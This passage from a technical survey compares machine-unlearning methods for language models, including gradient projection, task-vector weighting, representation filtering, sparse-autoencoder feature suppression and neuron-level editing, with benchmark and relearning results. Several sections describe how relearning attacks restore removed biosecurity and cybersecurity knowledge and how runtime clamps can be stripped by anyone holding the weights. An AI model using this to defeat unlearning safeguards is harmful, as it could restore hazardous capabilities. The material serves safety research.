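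No other protected step of the same length would lower the forget loss more. Any protected step v is at a right angle to g_∥, so it changes the forget loss by g_⊥ · v, which, for a fixed length, is most negative when v points directly against g_⊥. If g_⊥ is zero, no step can lower the forget loss without disturbing the retain loss, at least to first order. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a real conflict between the two goals. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a similar result for single directions of an update, showing that where the two gradients conflict strongly, any change that improves one objective worsens the other. Projection can avoid such a direction, but the two objectives still conflict along it.

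### Why the guarantee is only local

The approximation treats the retain loss as a flat slope, but the real loss curves. Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting drift for a step along −g_⊥:

L_r(θ + Δ) ≤ L_r(θ) + (M/2) η² ‖g_⊥‖²

Here M limits how quickly the retain gradient can change as the weights move. Halving the step size quarters the bound for each step but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, so the total bound is halved. The subspace also rotates as the weights change, so GU has to refresh it during training.

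Curvature matters from the beginning because GU builds the subspace from a retention loss that is at its minimum before unlearning starts. This loss compares the model's predictions on retain text with those of the original model. Its gradient is initially zero, so every update satisfies the first-order condition.

The retain set is only a sample, so the subspace estimated from it can differ from the true one. The part of the forgetting update that still affects retained knowledge grows with the sine of the angle between the two subspaces. Adjacent knowledge that no retain text covers is protected only by chance.

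Which directions count as being at right angles depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If Adam halves the first component of (4, −2), the model moves along −(2, −2) and the retain loss rises by 2η. GU therefore measures angles after rescaling each weight separately. This rescaling still doesn't account for correlations between weights, and Adam also mixes in gradients from earlier steps, when the subspace was different.

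The practical algorithm departs further from the theory. It projects only the updates to the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer. It also keeps a limited amount of g_∥ where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Zhou and colleagues describe those components as helpful to retention. But under the paper's sign convention, a step along such a component raises the retain loss, so this rule appears to be backwards. They acknowledge that a rule of this kind may lose the guarantee.

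### What GU changes in practice

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods and ran them on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which gives 72 comparisons. Their main measure was extraction strength, which is how readily a model reproduces a memorised answer when prompted with part of it.

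One of the largest gains came with UNDIAL, which trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions. When UNDIAL removed 10% of the authors from the 3-billion-weight model, extraction strength on the retain set was 0.35 without GU and 0.79 with it, compared with 0.87 before unlearning. Extraction strength on the forget set was about 0.04 with or without GU. Over all 72 comparisons, GU improved retention in 66 and a general usefulness score in 62, but made forgetting worse in 21. In 29 comparisons, neither these three measures nor the fourth, privacy, got worse.

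On the smallest model, GU lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.28 to 0.12 whether the subspace had one direction per weight matrix or 32, and usefulness barely differed. If one direction is enough, the benefit may not come from covering the retain-gradient subspace thoroughly. However, the comparison leaves out retention, where more directions should help most.

The gains on hazardous knowledge were smaller. The model Zephyr scored 44.5% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP before unlearning. SimNPO, a milder method related to gradient ascent, lowered this to 41.9%, or 41.8% with GU. Adding GU to a weighted form of gradient ascent raised the cybersecurity score from 24.6% to 38.2% and MMLU from 25.5% to 55.0%. In that case GU prevented the model from collapsing, but much of the target knowledge also survived.

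Zhou and colleagues also tested GU on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, and compared optimisers and random seeds. They did not test relearning, so their results can't show whether GU removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

A developer may also receive several removal requests over time. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) builds its protected subspaces from earlier forget sets, so that handling a new request does not undo earlier forgetting.

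### Conflicting gradients: PCGrad and SAGO

The idea of projecting one gradient away from another is older than language-model unlearning. *UNO* (2025) traces it to multi-task learning, where a network can lose one skill while learning another. The method PCGrad acts only when two gradients point in opposing directions. In unlearning, it removes the forget gradient's component along the retain gradient and then adds the retain gradient itself:

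g = g_r + g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

In the two-weight example this gives (5, 0). A step against it lowers the retain loss by 5η and the forget loss by 10η.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the main task and forgetting as an auxiliary one. For each weight, its method, SAGO, uses the forget gradient if the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient if their signs differ, so the chosen gradient never has the opposite sign to the retain gradient. In the example, SAGO gives (2, 2), which lowers the retain loss by 6η but raises the forget loss by 8η. A rule that always favours retention can therefore undo some forgetting in a given step.

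That was not the typical outcome in training. Over 100 steps on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the average cosine between the combined gradient and the forget gradient was 0.17 for SAGO and 0.29 for PCGrad. The average cosine with the retain gradient was 0.57 for SAGO and 0.52 for PCGrad. Xiao, Li and colleagues state that SAGO always aligns better with retention when the two tasks have equal weight, but this isn't true of every pair of gradients. For g_r = (1, 0.1) and g_f = (0.01, −1), the cosine with the retain gradient is 0.20 for SAGO and 0.71 for PCGrad.

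The benchmark results are strong on general knowledge. With SimNPO and a retain term on Zephyr, the scores were as follows:

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| Plain sum of gradients | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| PCGrad | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came from PCGrad, and SAGO added one point. RMU reached 28.0% on biosecurity with an MMLU score of 50.1%. Applying PCGrad to each module separately worked slightly better than applying it to all the weights as one vector. With gradient ascent, MMLU was 53.0% for the separate version and 51.0% for the joint one.

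The methods preserved adjacent knowledge less well. RWKU, a benchmark about real people, tests a model on the people to be forgotten and on their "neighbours", the people related to them. Xiao, Li and colleagues removed 50 people from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and compared its answers with the correct ones. The neighbour score was 85.1 before unlearning. Afterwards, it was 56.9 in SAGO's best result, 53.5 with PCGrad and 44.9 with the plain sum. SAGO did clearly better than the other two, but its best score was still a third below the original. The tests on WMDP and RWKU did not include relearning.

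### Weighting each parameter's subtraction

Task arithmetic makes a model forget without a long series of unlearning steps. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set, records how every weight changed, and subtracts those changes, called a task vector, from the weights of the model that should forget. Subtracting the whole task vector also damages knowledge the model should keep when that knowledge uses the same weights.

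Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, shrink the subtraction separately for each weight:

θ_new = θ_full − w ⊙ (θ_forget − θ₀)

w_i = |g_f,i|^τ / (|g_f,i|^τ + |g_r,i|^τ)

Here θ_full is the model to be edited, θ₀ is the model before it learned either set, θ_forget is the copy of θ₀ trained on the forget set alone, and ⊙ multiplies weight by weight. If the retain gradient for some weight is three times as large as the forget gradient, the method keeps 25% of the subtraction when τ = 1, and 10% when τ = 2. SAGO uses the signs of the gradients to detect conflict, while this method compares only their sizes.

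On TOFU, with the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, average extraction strength on the retain set was 0.21 after plain task arithmetic and 0.38 and 0.41 after the weighted versions, compared with 0.75 for a model that had never seen the forget set. Extraction strength on the forget set rose a little, from 0.06 with plain task arithmetic to 0.07 and 0.08 with the weighted versions. Both weighted versions beat gradient ascent and NPO, a bounded form of gradient ascent, on retention, even when those methods had a retain term. Results on the 3-billion-weight model were similar.

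TOFU suits the method because the model learns about the dataset's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so a clean θ₀ exists. A developer who wants to remove knowledge learned during pretraining has no such model. Cai and colleagues also tested the edited models after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and can bring back forgotten material, but their main experiments did not include relearning.

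### Directions that many texts have in common

SAGO and weighted task arithmetic treat single weights as the unit of separation. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that this is the wrong place to filter. When a model trains on a text, the update to one of its matrices has the form

ΔW = −η Σ g_t a_tᵀ

where a_t is the activation that enters the matrix at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. Each term is a rank-one change like the plain edit in the two-key example, so it spreads to any other text with a similar activation.

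Most of an activation is not specific to one fact. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact or by forgetting what "capital" means. When Sondej and Yang computed the forgetting update for this sentence on a small Llama model, it had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid and Spain, so it was broad enough to affect a different fact. Its similarity with the update for the Portuguese version of the Paris fact was only 0.04, so it was too narrow to remove the same fact in another language.

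They then used a third fact, about Rome and Italy, to predict which parts of the update would damage the Madrid fact. They measured the update's useful effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Masking single weights left damage equal to 33% of that effect, and masking whole rows and columns left 5%. Rows and columns correspond to single components of g and a. Because of superposition, one component can serve several concepts, so CIR removes directions instead.

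The method collects activations and output gradients from the forget texts and finds their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It removes the mean direction first and then the leading components v_i:

a_new = a − Σ (a · v_i) v_i

It does the same to the output gradients and computes the weight update from the cleaned vectors. By default, it uses 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, and recomputes them after every pass through the data.

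Suppose the France sentence produces the activation (10, 1, 0) and the Spain sentence produces (10, 0, 1). An update computed from the France sentence affects the Spain sentence 100/101, or 99%, as strongly as it affects the France sentence. Once CIR removes the shared first direction, the vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the update no longer affects the Spain fact.

GU removes the parts of an update that would change the loss on retain examples. CIR removes common directions, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the target. It can find these directions without any retain text, but it doesn't guarantee that the retain loss will stay the same. Within one layer, CIR's protection doesn't depend on small steps, because a cleaned update leaves the layer's output along a removed direction exactly unchanged. AlphaEdit has the same property for the keys it protects.

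### Why selectivity may also slow relearning

Shared directions could explain why relearning recovers facts the attacker never supplies. If unlearning breaks a general concept that biology texts rely on, training on any biology text can repair that concept and bring back the "forgotten" facts. An update that spares the shared directions leaves much less for such training to repair.

Sondej and Yang looked for this pattern in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning attack. They recorded the accuracy on WMDP questions when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. The attack never raised accuracy above that level, so forgetting achieved before the threshold lasted, but the attack could usually reverse any later forgetting. They chose the threshold by trial and error, so the result needs confirmation on other data.

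In their main experiment, Sondej and Yang removed 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped CIR when error on WikiText, a sample of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. The baselines were gradient ascent with a retain term and Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes activations away from their original directions. Neither achieved much within that limit, so they were allowed 3%. Sondej and Yang then attacked each model by training it on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and testing it on the other 20%. CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best baseline on biosecurity and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the baselines' lasting reductions were close to zero.

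A different team's results give a better sense of scale. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined CIR with RMU and with MLP Breaking, the loss that Sondej and Yang designed for it, which pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, where random guessing scores about 25%, WMDP accuracy before and after relearning was:

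| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | MMLU (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8%, 45.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 64.1%, 63.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8%, 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |

CIR prevented nearly all the damage to MMLU with either loss. It made forgetting durable only when combined with MLP Breaking, so less collateral damage doesn't by itself mean that the knowledge is gone. RMU with CIR raised the WikiText error by 0.6% and 1.0%, which fits the proposed threshold. The results on a third dataset, about the dates of historical events, don't fit it. RMU with CIR raised the error by 10% there, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%.

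Xiao, Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why common directions recover first. For a simplified, linear model of training, they derive that the share of a change that relearning reverses along component k is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured recovery along the dominant components was often above 90%, and it was much lower along the minor ones.

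CIR filters the update, whereas the paper's own method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after relearning to 31.6% on cybersecurity and 26.4% on biosecurity. When the same number of random directions was removed instead, cybersecurity accuracy was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, not just the number.

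### From common directions back to the retain set

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a successor to CIR, shrinks dominant directions gradually instead of deleting them. The tests covered five datasets and three models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. All methods had the same limit on how far predictions on WikiText could drift. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the target answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five baselines, which included RMU. An attacker who knew the method and trained only in the directions it edits recovered less than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

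The method works less well on tendencies than on facts. For replies that encourage animal abuse, the reduction that remained after relearning was only 13%. Sondej and Yang had expected this, because the representations behind a tendency are often common across texts, so a filter for common directions would remove them from the update.

Sondej and colleagues ran their main experiments with directions from the forget set, but directions from retain gradients did better in later tests. The version they now recommend divides the update along each leading direction by an estimate of its variance on retain data. They derive this rule as the one that forgets most for a given change in the model's behaviour on retained text. GU has nearly the same aim but allows no first-order change, whereas this version shrinks the update most in the directions that retained text depends on. BetaEdit and FisherEdit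 relax AlphaEdit's strict projection in a similar way.

These relearning results come from removing hundreds of facts at a time, using short sentences written to contain little besides the target fact. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly benign material, so experts would have to write better ones, and publishing those would be a security risk.

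## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

CIR looks for separable directions among principal components. These are perpendicular, so if the superposition hypothesis is right, there are too few of them to give each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, removes this limit by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. A developer can then try to suppress the features that belong to the target knowledge and leave the rest alone.

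### More directions than dimensions

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature activations a, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, collect the activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to minimise

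‖ĥ − h‖² + λ Σ a_i

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much of the activation is missing when it is rebuilt from the features. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead, or keep only the k largest feature activations.

The two-key example shows how the sparsity penalty helps separate the concepts. Suppose t = (1, 0), r = (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) are now the directions of three features in a plane, and t is the target. A text about the retained concept r produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). This equals both 2r and 1.2t + 1.6(0, 1), so both descriptions reconstruct it exactly. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second, which favours the first. The target feature is inactive in that description, so suppressing it changes nothing. Projecting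 out the direction t would have left (0, 1.6) and damaged the retained concept.

The argument assumes that few concepts are present at once and that training finds the directions the model really uses.

### Scoring features on forget and retain texts

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, choose features with two measures. They first rank features by how many more tokens activate them in the forget set than in the retain set, and keep the top k. From these they keep only the features whose total activation on the forget set is several times their total on the retain set. An invented example, with two sets of equal size, shows why they need both:

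| Feature | Active tokens (forget, retain) | Total activation (forget, retain) |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation in abstracts | 5,000, 4,000 | 6,500, 5,000 |
| Viral infection | 900, 50 | 2,700, 100 |
| One rare virus | 30, 0 | 90, 0 |

With k = 2, the first step keeps the punctuation feature (a difference of 1,000) and the infection feature (850). It drops the rare-virus feature, even though that feature is the most specific of the three. The second step drops the punctuation feature, whose ratio is only 1.3, and keeps the infection feature, whose ratio is 27.

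The simplest way to suppress the selected features is to subtract their contributions from the activation:

h_new = h − α Σ a_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i and the sum covers the selected features. With α = 1 this sets them to zero. Many studies go further and clamp them to a negative value.

### Clamping features while the model runs

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using two of Google's Gemma models, each with about 2 billion weights, and the biosecurity questions of WMDP. One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats activated it. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the older model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. When they clamped the feature to about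 −20, the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. The feature never takes negative values on its own, so this pushed the activation well outside its normal range.

Clamping 10 to 20 features in the newer model made it forget the answers to a large share of the questions. Clamping added less error on ordinary web text than RMU did, but it reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the dictionaries or the interventions would have to improve a lot.

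As a control, they used the selected features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. This worked much worse on the newer model but just as well on the older one, which suggests that the biology features in the older model were acting as a detector and that almost any large push would spoil the answer.

Two studies from 2025 improved the detector. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) clamps a single feature associated with refusals whenever any selected biology feature exceeds a threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the biosecurity score from 58.6% to 27.2% and the score on four MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU lowered the biosecurity score to 31.5% with no loss on MMLU. The biology features only trigger the clamping, so the result is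 weak evidence that they contain the knowledge.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSG, a method that checks the whole input before clamping any features. DSG measures the share of tokens that activate a selected feature, and intervenes only if that share is higher than in 95% of the retain texts. They tested it on 522 biosecurity questions that Gemma-2-2B-it had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. After the intervention, the model got 29.6% of them right, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the 2024 method, with each method tuned to keep at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. But the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and the retain texts came from general Wikipedia articles, so the test did not cover most knowledge adjacent to biosecurity.

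All three methods suppress knowledge by clamping features and leave the weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still there, and Khoriaty and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily remove the clamp. Muhamed and colleagues report that DSG resists relearning better than gradient-based methods do, but an attacker with the weights could run the model without DSG and would have nothing to relearn.

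### Writing the change into the weights

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureErase, which finds the features that a private fact activates strongly, uses the autoencoder's matrix to trace each one back to the feed-forward layer's hidden activations, and sets matching entries of the layer's second matrix to zero. Neuron-based methods instead set whole columns of that matrix to zero. The published formula doesn't make clear which entries FeatureErase changes, because it uses the feature's number as the row number even though there are more features than rows.

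Chen and colleagues first checked whether features separate facts better than neurons do. They picked five kinds of facts, such as who employs someone, and varied their share of a fixed set of 2,591 facts from 0% to 100%. Features associated with those kinds were nearly inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose. The corresponding neurons were already active at zero and changed little. In another test, on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the selected features lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for neurons. Reconstruction error may account for part of the 85%, because the feature test replaced each activation with the autoencoder's version and the neuron test did not. In 2026, other researchers argued that neuron activations don't need to be split into features.

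For the erasure test, they fine-tuned two Gemma 2 models on 1,500 invented private facts, each with six phrasings, and then tried to remove them. The approximate results were:

| Measure | FeatureErase | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the private question | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails when the question is reworded | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Features did better on both sides of the trade-off, with an especially large gap on reworded questions. But the paper doesn't measure relearning, and facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to isolate than facts learned in pretraining.

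CRISP changes the weights by training with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to chosen weight matrices. It minimises three losses together: the activation of the selected features on forget texts, the distance between the new and original activations on retain texts, and the same distance at the final layer on 20 harmless sentences about the target subject. The autoencoder is needed only during training, so there is no clamp for an attacker to remove afterwards.

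Ashuach and colleagues used expert virology abstracts as the forget set and general biology abstracts as the retain set, and tried 200 settings for each method. The biosecurity results were as follows, where "biology" means the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU:

| Model | Method | WMDP | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
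| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

CRISP removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU while keeping nearly all the harmless biology. Models also wrote better about harmless related subjects after CRISP than after RMU. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", Llama continued sensibly about viral proteins after CRISP but produced gibberish after RMU. The differences were smaller on cybersecurity. CRISP lowered Llama's cybersecurity score to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but Llama scored slightly higher after RMU on the computer science questions and on MMLU as a whole.

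*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents a third method, PISCES, which applies the autoencoder to the weights themselves. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of its neurons' outgoing weight vectors, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also decompose those vectors. PISCES finds the vectors that strongly activate a target feature, sets that feature to a negative value, and writes the reconstructed vectors back into the matrix. It chooses features by the words they make more or less likely, followed by a manual check, and doesn't compare their activity on forget and retain texts.

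### Whether the knowledge comes back

An edit to the weights can still be suppression. Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether CRISP withstands attempts to extract the knowledge, and a different group has since run the test. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to cannabis, one at a time. They then trained each edited model on paragraphs about the concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions. Accuracy on four-option questions was:

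| Model | Original | After CRISP | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 73.3% | 32.9% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.4% | 36.9% | 76% |

Relearning restored just over half of the lost accuracy on Gemma and about four-fifths on Llama. The figures for RMU were 56% and 70%, so training against selected features did not make forgetting more durable.

Suslik and colleagues trace part of the problem to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent word fragments before the first layer. The usual methods don't change these embeddings. When the researchers also subtracted concept-related directions from fewer than 200 embeddings per concept, accuracy after CRISP and relearning fell to 42% on Gemma and 52% on Llama.

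PISCES withstood relearning better in its own paper, which tested 11 concepts using questions without answer options. On Llama, accuracy fell to 7.7% of its original level and recovered to 65% after relearning, compared with 93% for RMU and slightly over 100% for AlphaEdit. But when Suslik and colleagues gave PISCES models four options to choose from, accuracy on eight concepts fell from 74.2% to 60.5% on Gemma and from 86.2% to 51.5% on Llama. The models had mostly stopped producing the answers but could often recognise them.

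### Faults in the dictionary

An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. If a method replaces the activation with its reconstruction, the error reaches later layers even when the text doesn't concern the target. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) found that this lowered performance on retained knowledge before any features were removed. The paper's method therefore subtracts only the selected features from the original activation, as in the formula above, which keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. CRISP avoids the problem because its finished model runs without the autoencoder. PISCES can't avoid it, because each rewritten vector carries some error, so it rewrites only the vectors that strongly activate a target feature. Even so, MMLU scores tended to be lower after removing concepts with more selected features, with a correlation of −0.64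 over the 11 concepts.

The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. Chen and colleagues compared dictionaries of four sizes, the largest eight times the smallest, and found that features split into finer ones as the dictionary grew. The finer features stayed in the same regions of the network, so the researchers suggest that size may matter little, but they leave the question open. Suppressing one part of a split feature leaves the other parts active. A method can select more of the parts, but suppressing more features can cause more side effects. In the 2024 study, clamping 10 features added less error on web text than clamping 20 or 50.

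Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for viruses and a specific one for smallpox. A text about smallpox should activate both, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the smallpox feature activates and its direction includes the general virus direction. Suppressing the virus feature would then miss smallpox. Choosing features by their activity on the forget set helps, because the smallpox feature is active on texts about smallpox whatever its label. This method fails if the forget set rarely mentions smallpox, as with the rare virus in the invented example.

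Features shared by target and adjacent texts are a more basic obstacle. Ashuach and colleagues list the features that CRISP selected for hazardous biology, and many concern viruses, vaccines, immune responses and the spread of disease. These features distinguish virology from the rest of biology, but doctors need most of the knowledge they represent. Two others in Gemma were labeled as being about flowers and financial crises, but closer inspection showed that the first also responded to viral replication and the second to poisonings and terrorism. General biology questions are a poor test of the damage to adjacent knowledge, because a model could lose much of its knowledge of virology and still do well on them.

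CRISP lowers the selected features only on forget texts and keeps all activations steady on retain texts, so a feature may stay active in a medical article but be inactive in a hazardous one. DSG aims for the same result by assessing the input as a whole. Both methods rely on retain texts that cover the adjacent subject. When Suslik and colleagues used general Wikipedia sentences instead, CRISP protected neighbouring topics no better than RMU did. On Llama, accuracy on these topics fell from 92.4% to 76.6% with CRISP and to 78.0% with RMU. On questions without answer options, CRISP's score fell from 79.3% to 43.4%.

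These methods can remove only knowledge that the dictionary's features capture. PISCES worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features in the dictionary, and worse on uranium, which did not. Suslik and colleagues applied an existing dictionary to token embeddings, which it had not been trained on, and found usable features for only four of eight concepts. The features they found for Harry Potter were for magic and witchcraft rather than the characters' names. New autoencoders trained on the embeddings had features for all eight concepts on Gemma and seven on Llama, but erasure was still much weaker than with a simpler matrix factorisation.

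Better training data may not be enough, because the more variation a feature explains, the more it lowers the reconstruction loss. Zehavi and colleagues measured variation in a small Qwen model trained on TOFU's fictional authors. The variation along the three leading directions of background text was about 329 times as large as the variation along the three leading directions left in the forget texts after they removed the background directions. At that ratio, explaining one more per cent of the background variation lowers the loss about three times as much as explaining all of the target variation.

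Their method, SCALPEL, therefore changes the training objective. It rewords each author's facts in many ways, then adds a loss that draws the feature activations for one author together and pushes them away from those for retain texts. For the five most selective features per author, average activity on the target was 1.9 times that on the background with an ordinary autoencoder and 24.5 times with SCALPEL. On three models with 1 to 2 billion weights, SCALPEL's trade-off between forgetting and retention was far better than the ordinary autoencoder's and competitive with RMU's. But SCALPEL is again a filter that acts while the model runs, and Zehavi and colleagues leave for future work the use of such features to guide permanent edits.

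## Single neurons as units of separation, and what unlearning does to them

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, two groups argued that neurons in current language models are much more specific than the field had believed. If they are right, a developer could find the neurons involved in the target knowledge and change only those, without using a sparse autoencoder, which loses part of each activation and may have no feature for the target.

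There is fairly good evidence that most neurons have a describable function. Anyone editing a model's weights also needs to know whether a neuron supports only the knowledge to be removed, because the same function can support the knowledge to be kept.

### What a neuron adds

In most current models, each hidden neuron of a feed-forward layer multiplies two readings of the input x:

a_i = σ(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

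The first factor is a gate, which stays near zero unless the input points far enough along g_i. The second can be positive or negative, so the activation a_i can be too. The layer's output is

Σ a_i w_i

where w_i is a fixed vector, the column of the layer's second matrix that belongs to neuron i. All the neuron can do is push the model's internal state along w_i or in the opposite direction. These two signs are the neuron's poles.

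Deleting neuron i removes a_i w_i from the output on every text. This changes almost nothing on texts where a_i is close to zero, but on all others the model loses the neuron's contribution, even if the text is unrelated to the target.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

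The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor will consider. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Another first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards such extra responses as ordinary generalisation and not as separate jobs, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain a network. But deleting a neuron removes its weak responses along with its strong ones, so deleting the first neuron to make the model forget the Titanic might also weaken its knowledge of steam engines.

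Cammarata also disputes the superposition hypothesis, mostly with evidence from image models. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable neurons. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes remained easy to interpret. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

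If language models behave the same way, an edit would encounter less accidental overlap between unrelated facts but more overlap between related ones. For example, if a small model had a single neuron for viruses, editing that neuron could not separate knowledge of vaccines from knowledge of pathogens.

Neurons that each respond to a single concept would not refute superposition outright. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, superposition is only one of several possible explanations for a neuron that fires on unrelated concepts. There is also contrary evidence from the image model AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components described that network more faithfully than its neurons did, and were easier to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so the architectural faults that Cammarata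 blames in InceptionV1 may have affected it too.

### Removing the weakest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

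They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only this description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

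Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Together, these results make neurons a credible alternative to learned features for studying a model.

They are weaker evidence about editing. A 2.9% rise in loss is small for a test that silences most of the layer, but large by the standards of careful unlearning. Sondej and Yang stopped their CIR edits when error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, although they used a different model and different text. Forgetting rare knowledge also hardly changes an average over ordinary text, so the average can hide it.

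### One word for two subjects

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by both what makes it fire and what it adds to the output. They read its output vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

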